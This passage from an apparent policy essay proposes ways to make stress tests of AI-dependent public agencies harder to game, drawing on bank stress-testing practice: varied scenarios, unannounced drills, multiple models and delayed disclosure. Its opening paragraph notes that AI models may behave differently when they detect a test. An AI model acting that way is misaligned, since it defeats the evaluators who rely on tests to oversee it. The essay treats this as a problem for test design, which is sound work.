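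Openness also has a benefit, because outsiders can find faults in a test's checks only if they can see them. In the same audit, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct solutions. AI models may behave differently when they detect a test, so an authority that tests the AI as well as the staff should make its cases look like ordinary work.

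### Designs that are harder to game

An authority could publish the standard and vary the scenario. The agency should know that its backlog must stay below 60,000, because it can't plan for a secret limit and the public can't debate one, but it doesn't need to know which system will fail. The scenarios should differ in kind as well as severity, unlike the two American scenarios of 2014. The AI might stop one year and give wrong answers the next, and in a third year the agency might lose its records too. These changes would make results harder to compare across years, so the authority could also repeat one standard scenario every time.

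Unannounced drills would deal with the cancelled leave and the paper team. They can also stop an agency from neglecting part of its work. Suppose there are ten kinds of claim and officers have forgotten how to decide two of them. A drill on one randomly chosen kind has a 20% chance of exposing this. A drill on three kinds has a 53% chance, and two such drills together have a 78% chance.

Using several models makes it harder to tailor a fallback to one of them. Suppose an agency keeps 85 officers, who can decide 4,250 claims a day. It passes under a model in which everyone comes to work. Under a model in which a tenth are ill, it decides 3,825 and fails. The Financial Services Forum, which represents large American banks, says that different modelling assumptions can produce significantly different results, and treats this as a reason for transparency. It is also a reason to publish the range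 of results. The Federal Reserve's new rules take a small step in this direction, since banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year and the worse result will count. Several models help less if they share a flaw, so Danielsson recommends using diverse models.

The authority could also make the first test exploratory, which would give agencies less reason to game it. Banking Dive reports that Barr has similarly proposed separating stress tests from capital requirements. In *Stress Tests and Policy*, Feldberg and Metrick propose using severe scenarios in calm times mainly to learn about new risks.

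Finally, the authority could disclose the details after a delay, as exam boards do with past papers. It could publish each drill's cases and model two years later, once it had replaced them, so that researchers could look for errors. It could publish national totals immediately but hold back each agency's result for six months, to give a weak agency time to retrain staff before an attacker learned about the weakness. If an agency disputed its result before the model was published, an independent reviewer could check the calculation in private.
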